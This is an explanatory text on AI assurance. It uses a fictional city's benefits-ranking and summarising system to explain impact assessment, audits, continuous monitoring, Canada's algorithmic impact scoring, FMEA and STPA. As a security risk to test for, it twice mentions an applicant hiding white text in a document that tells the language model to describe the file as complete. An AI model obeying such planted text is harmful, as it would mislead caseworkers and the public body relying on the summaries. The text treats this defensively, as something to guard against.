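# Continuous Assurance and Pre-Deployment Impact Assessment of AI Systems

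## What impact assessments, audits and continuous assurance are

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) check their systems for ethical, legal and security problems before putting them to use, while they run, and again when they change. The main checks are impact assessment, testing, monitoring and auditing. Together they are called AI assurance, which means producing evidence that justifies confidence in a system or in the organisation running it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy and describes the work as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. The field is young, and *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey by the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, found neither a standard process for assessing AI risks nor a common vocabulary.

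### A city that checks benefit applications

A fictional city in the European Union receives 40,000 applications for benefits a year. A model ranks them by how much they seem to need a closer look, and a caseworker manually checks the top 5%, or 2,000 applications. The other 38,000 go through without a manual check. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text, summarises the documents applicants send in.

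The company that sold the city the language model is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or model and supplies it. The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. City analysts built the ranking model, so the city is both its provider and its deployer. The distinction matters because the provider knows how its model was trained, while only the city knows who its applicants are. Other glossaries define these roles differently. In the Australian government's *Terms and definitions*, the developer is a "producer", and "deployer" also covers a firm that supplies an AI system as part of a service.

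### What each check is for

| Activity | Question | When | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Whom may the system affect, and how? | Before deployment, with later updates | Usually staff of the provider or deployer, sometimes with outside experts and affected people |
| Audit | Does the system or organisation meet stated criteria? | At intervals, mostly after release | An auditor independent of the project, from inside or outside the organisation |
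| Monitoring | What is the system doing now, and has that changed? | Throughout operation | The staff who run it |
| Assurance | What evidence justifies confidence? | From first plans to retirement | All of these people together |

Continuous auditing combines the second and third rows. Automated checks repeatedly test a live system against criteria fixed in advance, and an auditor receives any deviations.

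An impact is something assessors can measure as a stand-in for a harm. *Assembling Accountability*, a comparison of impact assessments in several fields by the American research institute Data & Society, gives the example of a hiring algorithm with different error rates for men and women. The difference in error rates is the impact, and the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job. If assessors choose a poor measure, the results can look acceptable even when people are being harmed.

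Risk concerns how likely a future harm is and how bad it would be. In the city, an ethical risk is that single parents wait weeks longer for their money because their paperwork is more complicated. The city might defend this in court and still think it wrong. A regulatory risk is that the city starts feeding applicants' documents to the language model without the data protection impact assessment that EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. A security risk is that an applicant hides white text in a document instructing the language model to describe the file as complete. The Ada Lovelace Institute also asks whose risk is being considered, since a company may be thinking of its own reputation while the public is thinking of the people affected.

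### The disputed word "audit"

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) describes an audit as an examination of a system's outcomes, done mostly after deployment to find fault. It describes assurance as also covering how people built the system, and as continuing throughout the system's life with the aim of improvement. Kim and colleagues treat audits as one major element of assurance, but acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the wider activity.

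*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, reverses the relation between audit and assurance. It treats the audit as the broader activity, running through development and deployment, and assurance as the result, a degree of confidence graded in four levels. Higher levels cost more because the auditors verify more for themselves instead of taking it on trust. At the highest level, they can hope to rule out deception as well as honest error.

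Sources also disagree about who may audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats an algorithmic audit as a form of external scrutiny. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, lets an organisation audit itself, provided that the process is systematic, independent and objective about the evidence. A company that advertises an "audited" product may therefore mean that outsiders examined its confidential records, or that employees from elsewhere in the company did. A buyer has to ask who did the audit, against which criteria, and when.

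From here on, *audit* means an examination, by insiders or outsiders, of a system or organisation against stated criteria, leading to a documented conclusion. *Assurance* means the whole activity.

### Two origins

Impact assessment of this kind comes from environmental law, and in the United States from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970. Data & Society describes a 2014 case in which the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. To get a permit, it hired consultants. They recorded the state of the air, soil and water, looked for endangered species and historic remains, estimated how the wells would affect each, graded the effects by severity and proposed ways to reduce them. They also compared the plan with a smaller one and with drilling no wells. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages the land, opened the consultants'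 statement to public comment before issuing the permit.

AI assessments often lack two features of this procedure. The agency that judged the statement was separate from the company that had paid for it, whereas many proposals for AI let one organisation do both. The drilling plans also stayed the same while they were being assessed. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) points out that software teams work in short, repeated cycles, which makes it hard to keep a system unchanged for long enough to assess it.

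Continuous auditing comes from accounting, where large companies had moved their records into databases that changed all day and left no paper to inspect. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018; first published 1989) showed how to build audit modules into a company's own programs, as code that captures what an auditor needs while the programs run. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published 1991) described a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for internal auditors.

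Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, explained how the Bell system worked. The software took copies of reports that a billing system already produced and drew numbers from them, such as the count of bills held back because of a serious error. These were the metrics. The auditors then wrote down relations that ought to hold between metrics. For billing, the relation was roughly this:

dollars billed = value of invoices received − value of invoices that failed checks − growth in the value of invoices held back

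Suppose invoices worth $10 million arrive, $200,000 worth fail the checks, and the total value of invoices being held back grows by $300,000. The bills should come to $9.5 million. If the system reports $9.1 million, the $400,000 gap needs explaining, and the software raises an alarm if the gap is larger than the auditors allow. Vasarhelyi recommended several levels of alarm, from minor faults in the audit software itself to crises that must be reported to top management. Tests that auditors would normally run once a year ran every day.

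Setting the thresholds was harder than doing the calculations. Vasarhelyi thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to say how large a deviation should trigger an alarm, and expected them to learn by running such a system. Deployers of AI face the same difficulty. Vasarhelyi also distinguished auditing from monitoring. Monitoring needs constant measurement, a standard of normal functioning, and managers who see deviations soon enough to step in. An ordinary audit comes after the event and does not meet those conditions.

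### Why one check is not enough

Some harms are hard to reverse. If a family loses its flat because a payment from the city came late, paying the full amount afterwards does not undo the move. Data & Society describes a similar chain in which a false match by facial recognition software leads to arrest, interrogation, time in jail and a damaged reputation. An audit that finds the fault a year later may protect the next person, but protecting the first would have required someone to anticipate the fault before release.

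Foresight has limits, though. Watkins and colleagues explain that before deployment, assessors predict from laboratory tests, design records and earlier cases, while afterwards they can observe, interview and measure. People who favour assessment after deployment argue that the effects we are worst at predicting are likely to be the most important to look for, and that these may become visible only after a system has been used in a particular workplace for some time. In the city, caseworkers might stop opening the original documents after a few months because the summaries are usually good. Testing the language model alone, however thoroughly, would not reveal that habit.

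Systems and their surroundings also change. The provider may replace its model, or a recession may bring in applicants unlike those in the old data. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or results that can make earlier evidence untrue. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a one-time assessment can quickly go out of date because of such changes. Sometimes only the use changes. Watkins and colleagues cite credit scores, which came from the lending business but are now also used to judge housing applications and set insurance premiums.

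Accuracy tests also miss the harm a system can do while working exactly as its designers specified. Facial recognition that never made a mistake could still frighten people away from a demonstration. Measurement therefore cannot replace impact assessment, which is broader and relies more on argument. The UK government recommends combining the two, with qualitative methods for uncertain or disputed questions, quantitative methods where there is something definite to measure, and fewer checks for low-risk uses.

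Watkins and colleagues stress that even a good assessment does not fix problems by itself. It gives information to people who may lack the power or the wish to act on it.

### The sequence from selection to re-assessment

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the international guidance on the subject, covers timing and scope, then thresholds, the assessment, approval, and finally monitoring and review. The city's version has seven steps.

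The city starts by listing its AI systems and deciding which need a close look. A tool that suggests meeting times gets a short note. The benefits system can determine whether people pay their rent on time, so it gets a full assessment, and the city names an official who will answer for it.

For the impact assessment, staff write down what the system does, which data it uses and whom it affects. They talk to applicants and caseworkers. Like the consultants in Wyoming, they compare the plan with alternatives, such as picking 2,000 applications at random or letting caseworkers choose. They then list possible harms and a safeguard for each, and set thresholds, which are values chosen before measurement to separate acceptable results from those that require action. For example, a summary might leave out a medical certificate, so the safeguard is that a caseworker opens the original documents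 before refusing anyone.

Testing comes next. The analysts run the ranking model on applications from earlier years whose outcomes they know. Colleagues check a sample of summaries against the source documents, and someone tries the white-text trick. Each resulting measurement is compared with its threshold.

The named official then decides whether to release the system, release it on conditions, send it back for more work, or drop it. The Ada Lovelace Institute includes dropping the system among the options when the risks are too great. An official who approves release also signs to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

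Monitoring begins once the system is live. About 770 applications arrive in an average week, and some 38 of them go to a manual check. Software counts those checks by district and type of benefit, while caseworkers log every summary they find wrong. If the city has ten districts, each averages about four checks a week, so it may take months to tell a real imbalance from chance. The city should decide before release how long it is prepared to wait.

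After a year, an auditor who had no part in building or running the system examines the records against stated criteria. The auditor checks, for example, whether the city set its thresholds before it saw the test results, and whether anybody responded when a count crossed a threshold. The auditor writes down a conclusion and the city corrects what failed. The language model is harder to audit because the provider holds the records of how it was built. *Frontier AI Auditing* holds that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if that model has also been audited. The same reasoning would apply to an audit of the city.

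Then the provider announces a new version of the language model. This is a trigger, meaning a date, change or event that starts a new assessment. The ranking model has not changed, so the staff only repeat the tests of the summaries and check whether the list of harms still holds. Judging when a change is large enough to count is difficult, as the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, so organisations often add a fixed date. The city also re-assesses the system on each anniversary of its release, even if nobody has noticed a change.

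## Deciding which systems to assess and how closely

Few organisations can fully assess every AI system, so they have to choose. They first need an inventory of the AI systems they use or plan to use, because a system missing from it won't be considered for assessment. They then need to triage the inventory, which means sorting the systems by how much harm each could do and assessing the most dangerous ones most closely.

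### Making the list

Clusif's *Fiche RIA Calendrier* (2026), guidance on the EU AI Act from a French association of information security professionals, advises organisations to list uses as well as systems, keep the list up to date, and include AI components inside other products. These embedded components are easy to miss. The fictional city knows about its own ranking model, but it may not know that its document archive supplier switched on automatic summaries in last month's update, because nobody at the city ordered the feature and no contract mentions it.

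Canada's experience shows how hard it is for a large government to identify its own AI systems. Federal departments have had to assess new automated decision systems since April 2020, but the government published its first government-wide register of AI systems only in November 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled the register from published impact assessments, access to information requests, answers to parliamentary questions, records of personal data holdings and a catalogue of services. They describe it as an early version meant to gather feedback.

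Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in the register. The entries came from 42 institutions, in a government with more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems were for government employees to use, 44% were still in development and 39% were in production. Some 21% used personal information, and another 24% of entries did not specify their data practices. The researchers hand-coded the written descriptions for what they said about staff training, uncertainty and human judgment, and found little on any of them. These findings about what the register leaves out are less reliable than the counts, because one author did the first round of coding, the others discussed and revised it, and the team calculated no measure of agreement between coders. The researchers worked only from the entries and did not observe any system in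 use.

To be useful for triage, a register entry must contain enough information to rank the system. One entry covers SSAName3, a name-matching tool that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the entry about how officers review its matches, so a reader cannot tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or must search someone. The fields that Das and colleagues list include the system's users, developer, data sources and capabilities, but not its impact level.

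They also looked for Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process visas and permits for study and work. Lawyers and researchers have argued about it for years, but no entry carries that name. The department may have left it out or listed it under another description, and in either case a person who knows it as Chinook cannot find it.

### Sorting by legal category

The simplest way to triage AI systems is to check whether they fall into a predefined category. The US Office of Management and Budget took this approach in Memorandum M-25-21, which it sent to federal agencies in April 2025. The memorandum defines a use of AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, and it lists uses that are presumed to qualify. Agencies must apply the same minimum practices to every high-impact use, including testing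 before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal. They had a year to put these in place, after which they had to stop any use that did not comply unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

The EU AI Act also sorts systems by category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover high-risk uses that include evaluating who is eligible for essential public benefits, but Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) lists four exemptions, including one for preparatory tasks.

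A category is quick to apply, and nobody can avoid it by slightly lowering a score. But people can dispute its wording, such as "principal basis" in the American memorandum. The city's ranking model refuses nobody, so the city could argue that the caseworker's reading is the principal basis for any refusal. A critic could answer that the model alone determines who faces the check and the resulting delay. Both interpretations are plausible, and a great deal of checking depends on which one is accepted. Categories also impose the same minimum practices on a system that barely qualifies as on one that could ruin thousands of people.

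### Canada's gate and score

Canada combines the two methods in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The Secretariat sets administrative policy for federal departments. The directive uses a category test to determine which systems it covers, then a score to determine how much it requires of each.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions:

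- A department covered by the directive uses the system. About 97 institutions qualify. The tax agency and the armed forces do not.
- The department developed or bought the system after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- The system contributes to an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgment.
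- It is in production, which includes a pilot whose outputs affect real clients.

The directive can cover systems that do not use AI, such as a set of hand-written rules, and systems that leave the final decision to a human. The guide's examples include triaging applications by machine-defined criteria and summarizing client information for an officer who determines eligibility. Both halves of the city's benefits system would therefore be in scope if a Canadian department ran them, and no one would have to settle what counts as a principal basis. Spam filters are out of scope, as are programs that sort applicants by age because a regulation requires it. The directive also excludes national security systems, although the guide encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can.

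Systems that pass the gate go through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire. Its 65 risk questions add up to a raw impact score:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, clients served) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, developer) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (how explainable it is, whether it learns in use) | 9 | 15 |
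| Decision (what kind of decision it supports) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (rights, health, income, reversibility) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, security class, bias controls) | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, or what the department is doing to reduce the risks. Consultation is worth up to 10 points, and measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy are worth up to 67, for a total of 77. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score if the department earns at least 80% of these points, and nothing otherwise. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four levels the project falls into.

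A project that scored every available point for impact and for the decision, and zero elsewhere, would have only 60 of 169 points, or 36%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real project would score zero everywhere else, but the scoring counts a point for sensitive data the same as a point for harm to somebody's rights, and slightly more points are available for data. Kaye, in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the Secretariat's team sets the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. That is reasonable, but the weights are still judgments, even though the total looks precise.

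### What each level costs

The level determines the duties. These are the main ones that vary, as the 2023 text of the directive set them:

| Duty | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
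| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

If a Level III or IV system contributes to a refusal, the client must also get an individual explanation. Other duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers early, testing for bias, monitoring outcomes and telling people how to challenge a decision.

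A department does not lower a project's level by carrying out the duties. If it hires the reviewer and trains the staff for a Level III project, the project stays at Level III until the department completes a new assessment with updated facts.

### One point either way

Suppose the city borrows the questionnaire, and the benefits system gets a raw score of 95 out of 169, or 56%, which is Level III. Its mitigation score is 61 out of 77, or 79.2%. This is just below the threshold for a deduction, so the system stays at Level III.

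Now give the city one more point. It might consult another group of applicants, or somebody might answer one question a little more generously. With 62 points the mitigation score is 80.5%, and the 15% deduction applies:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 ÷ 169 = 48%

The system is now at Level II, although applicants face the same model with the same errors. Under the 2023 duties, a human no longer has to make the final decision, and the top official no longer has to approve the system.

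The deduction changes the level only for raw scores of roughly 26–29%, 51–59% and 76–88%. A project at 65% drops to 55% and remains at Level III. The top band is more troubling, because the deduction can lower the level for about half the scores in that band. A department whose system has a raw score of 85% can reduce it to 72%, and the department's own head then decides whether to let the system run, instead of ministers.

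One argument for this design is that the deduction is limited to 15%, so a system with a raw score above about 88% stays in Level IV however many safeguards a department lists. The 80% threshold also gives departments a reason to do most of what the questionnaire asks about. But departments get no deduction until the 62nd point, when they get all of it, and further points don't increase it. A deduction that grew with every point would remove that jump, although a small change in score could still move a system from one of the four levels to another.

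The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they cannot answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it means that unknown risks are scored as low.

The city could easily run into this, because the provider may not say how it trained the language model. If 12 of the 95 raw points depend on answers the city does not have, its score falls to 83, or 49%, which is Level II again, this time without any extra mitigation. Scoring unknown risks at the maximum would instead give the city a reason to press its provider for answers. But it would also push many early projects into high levels before their designers had settled the details. That may be why the Secretariat chose otherwise, although its instructions give no reason.

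Some safeguards limit the damage. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, when they should know more, and they publish the second version. They must be ready to produce evidence for their answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells the expert reviewers to begin by checking the answers and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated assessment, they should pause the review until the department has resolved the discrepancies.

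Level I projects are exempt from that check, so no outside expert has to read the answers for a system that lands at Level I because some answers were unknown. The department also picks the reviewers and may pay them. The guide calls for a declaration of conflicts of interest, recommends experts from outside the department, and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Even so, the separation is weaker than in the Wyoming drilling case.

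### How departments have used it

In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (2022), Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted five published assessments. All three worked on the policy at the Secretariat, but they were writing for a consultation and not giving the government's official view. They noted that the rules covered only systems from after April 2020 and that the pandemic had pulled staff away. They also thought many institutions might not have heard of the directive. Possible consequences ranged from training to financial penalties for individuals, but the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone.

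By August 2024 the number of published assessments had risen to 22. Kaye found that nearly half came from the immigration department. Others came from the departments for employment, transport and veterans, and from the federal police, which had assessed a tool for classifying images of child sexual exploitation. The immigration department may automate more than the rest or may comply more, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

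Nobody has published the number of systems that should have had an assessment, so the count cannot be turned into a compliance rate. Das and colleagues cite a register of automated government tools, hosted at Western University in Ontario, in which only 4% of 303 tools had a publicly available government assessment. They add that completed assessments are rare in the federal register too, and see a gap between the formal duty to assess and what the public can find. The gap is real, but 4% is not a compliance rate either. Many government tools do not need an assessment because they are too old, support no administrative decision, or belong to a body outside the directive.

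Benoit Deshaies, who directed the Secretariat's work on responsible AI, told Kaye that the published assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. Departments had often left the early ones to their IT staff, who may know little about law or human rights. Deshaies said that assessments tend to be more robust when a department works with the Secretariat's team, but departments do not have to.

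Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, described a deeper problem in testimony to a parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca. Departments trying to carry out the duties wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one. A department required to test for bias can't tell whether a system passes if no rule sets how much bias is too much. Vasarhelyi had seen the same difficulty with audit alarms.

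Still, publication has given outsiders useful information. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia and a critic of the process, told Kaye about an assessment of a tool that triages applications to an international youth work programme. The department had attached its analysis of the tool's effects by gender and age. Tao and other lawyers had requested this kind of document before, with little success. The analysis helped them discover that travel history, medical requirements and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants. Lawyers can use this information in a client's case regardless of the level the questionnaire assigned to the tool.

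### How the Secretariat has responded

The Secretariat has kept revising the rules, and several revisions address these complaints. The April 2023 amendments, which followed the third review, extended the directive to decisions about federal employees. They required departments to test the model as well as the data for bias, and to publish the assessment and either the expert review or a summary of it before a system goes live. They also changed how often the directive itself is reviewed, from every six months to every two years.

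The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) addressed compliance by proposing that a senior official approve each assessment and, before launch, send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the requirements. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview of these summaries. Level I systems would need a notice to clients, and projects at Levels I and II would need a senior official's approval, which would narrow the gap between their requirements and those at Level III. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would also have departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and each time an official overrides the system, and use those records to correct faults.

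The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 and says the changes strengthened senior-level accountability, transparency, testing and monitoring. Departments must now approve their assessments as well as review and update them, and the Secretariat says it oversees compliance.

The questionnaire has also grown, from 85 questions at the time of the 2024 proposals to 106. One proposed addition concerns how badly people would be affected if the system wrongly included or overlooked them. For the city, this means both honest applicants whose payments are delayed by an unnecessary check and applicants whose lost certificate a caseworker would have noticed. With more questions, assessors are less likely to forget a risk but more likely to reach a question they cannot answer, in which case they are still instructed to choose the lowest score.

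## Working out who could be harmed before deployment

The city's benefits system needs a full assessment, so staff must work out whom it could harm, how badly, and what to do about it. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on the order in which to do this work. An organisation that wants a certificate would have to follow ISO/IEC 42001 instead, the management standard, which includes impact assessment among many other duties.

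### From intended use to review date

Assessors begin by writing down what the system is for, which in the city's case is choosing applications to check and summarising documents. ISO/IEC lists unintended uses and foreseeable misuse under separate headings. A caseworker might take a high rank as a sign of fraud and treat the applicant like a suspect. The housing department might ask for the rankings to decide whose flat to inspect. Nobody at the city plans either use, but both would be easy once the rankings exist. Security staff cover deliberate attacks, such as white text hidden in a document, in a separate threat modelling exercise.

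The assessment then covers the data, the models and the place where the system will run, including the languages used there. Many of the city's applicants send in documents in Polish or Arabic, and a language model may summarise some languages worse than others.

Staff then list the people affected. The list includes applicants, as well as their children and landlords, who rely on the payments but never use the system. Some people may not apply at all because they have heard that a computer checks applications for fraud. They don't appear in the city's data, so staff will find them only by asking around.

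An impact assessment should examine benefits as carefully as harms. The city hopes to pay most applicants quickly, but it could pay 38,000 of them just as fast by picking the other 2,000 at random for checks. If the model has a benefit, it must be that caseworkers find more errors per check.

For each harm, staff estimate severity and likelihood. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 checks involve single parents, and one check in ten takes longer than four weeks. Then about 50 single-parent families a year get their money a month late, and some miss the rent. The city decides to make a provisional payment after ten working days. If staff expect this to reach nine in ten of those families, the residual risk is the roughly five families a year who still wait.

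| | A check delays a payment | A summary leaves out a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Single parents and their children | Applicants with an illness or disability |
| Severity | High, since a family can lose its flat | High, since the city may refuse someone who qualifies |
| Likelihood | About 50 families a year | About 20 checks a year, if one summary in 100 has this fault |
| Safeguard | Provisional payment after ten working days | Caseworker opens the originals before refusing anyone |
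| Residual risk | About 5 families a year | Unknown until the city sees whether caseworkers keep opening them |
| Owner | Head of the benefits office | Head of the benefits office |
| Review date | Three months after release | Three months after release, or when the provider changes the model |

These figures are guesses because the system has not run yet. Writing them as numbers still helps because monitoring can later show that they were wrong, whereas almost any result would be consistent with an entry such as "medium likelihood".

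The "unknown" in the last column is typical of real assessments. Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes*, a summary of research with more than 60 companies, reports that many struggled to get information from outside developers. They also found it hard to judge whether their safeguards worked, partly because test conditions differ from real ones.

Staff can also fill in every row and still protect the organisation instead of the people it could harm. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), a study of privacy professionals, reports that one of their main difficulties is that assessments focus on risks to the organisation instead of risks to the people whose data it holds. An assessor with that focus would record the late payments as "complaints and bad press", and might propose a press officer as the safeguard.

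### Scoring each way the system can fail

Identifying the harms to include in such a table is harder than filling it in. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1940s using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from a system's parts.

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. Analysts list what each part has to do, and then the ways it could fail to do it, such as a bearing that cracks. They look for the causes of each failure and trace its effects on the part and on the whole system. Then they score its severity (S), how often it occurs (O) and how difficult it is to detect (D), and multiply the scores:

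risk priority number = S × O × D

Finally they propose actions to prevent the failure or limit its effects. Suppose the city uses scales from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst:

| Failure | S | O | D | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check stalls while the caseworker is on leave, and a family misses the rent | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| A summary misspells the landlord's name, and the caseworker has to look it up | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |
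| A summary leaves out a medical certificate, and the city refuses the applicant | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |

The missed rent and the misspelt name both score 54. If the city has money to fix only one, it has no reason, based on the scores, to choose the missed rent. A weekly list of stalled checks might lower the missed rent's detection score to 2 and its product to 36. It would then rank below the misspelling, although a family can still lose its home. Multiplying the scores also treats a severity of 9 as three times as bad as a severity of 3, which nobody has established. The city can avoid the worst of these problems by dealing first with every failure of severity 8 or more, however rare, and using the product only to rank the rest.

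Assessors also need to consider many kinds of failure in AI systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to cover data, models, tools, attacks, governance and human problems such as automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Human problems affect whether anyone catches the technical ones. A missing certificate is fairly easy to notice while caseworkers open the original documents. Once they stop opening them, its detection score might rise from 3 to 8 and its total from 72 to 192, without any change to the software.

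### Finding harm when every part works

Examining a system's parts separately is less useful when the problem comes from how they interact. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a flight simulator whose brake pedals broke, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, and the programmers had left this movement out of the simulator. Without it, pilots pressed the brakes longer and harder than necessary, so the remedy was to improve the software.

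Leveson and Thomas's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to prevent. A loss can involve anything stakeholders value, from a life to a reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, the hazard is the escape of radioactive material, because engineers can control that but not the wind. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. They also advise against naming a cause such as "brake failure" at this stage, because analysts who settle on one cause early tend to overlook others.

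Analysts then draw the control structure, a map of who or what gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. For each instruction, they consider what happens if it is missing, comes when it should not, comes at the wrong time, or stops too soon or goes on too long. Any of these that leads to a hazard is an unsafe control action. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, the computer received a signal that the craft had touched down, and it switched off the thruster in mid-air, a command that would have been correct once the craft was on the ground.

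For the city, one line of the analysis might run like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | An eligible family loses its home |
| Hazard | The benefits office holds an eligible application past the day the rent is due |
| Control structure | The model selects applications; a caseworker reads the summary, then pays, refuses or requests a document; applicants respond by phone or post |
| Unsafe control action | The caseworker requests a certificate that the applicant has already sent |
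| How it could happen | The software summarises the first 30 pages, as its settings specify, and the certificate is on page 34 |
| Requirements | The screen must show which pages the summary does not cover; if a check lasts ten working days, the office must make a provisional payment |

The software followed its settings, and the caseworker reasonably asked for a document that seemed to be missing, so no part of the system failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system can create a hazard even when it operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

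The last row contains one requirement that prevents the hazard and another that limits the damage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the same two kinds of requirement for far more capable AI. The first reverses a hazard and requires safeguards to always match the model's capabilities. The second applies if the safeguards fall behind. The gap must then be detected, and either the safeguards strengthened or the model restricted. The method also extends to ethical harms. *E-LENS* (2025) counts loss of fairness as a loss, so the city could add a loss for single parents who wait longer than other applicants with equally sound claims.

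In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on software that produces images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had helped develop, evaluate or release such models. They then applied each method to how training data is prepared, how the model is combined with other software, and how an artist uses the product. Both methods revealed social and ethical problems as well as technical ones, even though the researchers had not adapted them for that purpose and knew little about how the model worked internally.

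Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, or roughly 60 to 70 hours for all six, and the team still described the result as illustrative. A city could spend that much time on its benefits system but hardly on every chatbot. The researchers also did the analysis themselves and didn't compare it with the work of people who had spent the same hours without a set method. The study therefore supports the claim that the methods can find such harms, but not that they find more than an unaided team would. The city also still has to estimate the likelihoods, because STPA doesn't supply them.

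### What the questions on a form lead people to notice

Most assessors will work from a questionnaire, which is quicker. Critics object that assessors who do this find only the harms the questionnaire mentions.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) studied 38 students on a university AI ethics course. In a single 80-minute online class, teams of three or four played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives. Their imaginary company had built a lifelike video chatbot, either for general use or for interviewing job candidates. Each team worked through one of three real impact assessment templates, from Microsoft, Canada's Treasury Board or the US government's CIO Council, and every student answered the same questions before and afterwards.

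Half of the students changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. The five students who now listed stereotyping among their top concerns had all used Microsoft's template, which has a prompt about it. Several students who had used the American template were now worried about children, and only that template had a question about them.

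That is good evidence for half of the objection. A question can prompt people to think of a harm, so leaving out the question probably means fewer people think of that harm. But some students listed harms that no one in the class had mentioned beforehand, such as lost jobs. The templates may have led them to these harms indirectly, or the students may have thought of them while talking.

Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and the 38 students were split across three templates and two products, so the groups were very small. Students playing a role also lack the knowledge and deadlines of people in a real company. No team spent the 80 minutes discussing the product without a template, so half the class might have changed its mind anyway. The results on stereotyping and children are harder to dismiss, because they differed by template.

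Some students could not see how the Canadian template calculated its score. Another student noticed that many of its questions on safeguards concerned only whether a procedure existed, so a company could write its own procedure and put anything in it.

One answer to the objection is a better report template. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) developed five versions of a template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. Eight practitioners and five experts then compared a report completed in the new template with one in the usual format, and found that the new one was more complete and covered a broader range of impacts. They judged only one example, an app that assists people in meetings, and experts can consider a report complete even when it omits an important harm.

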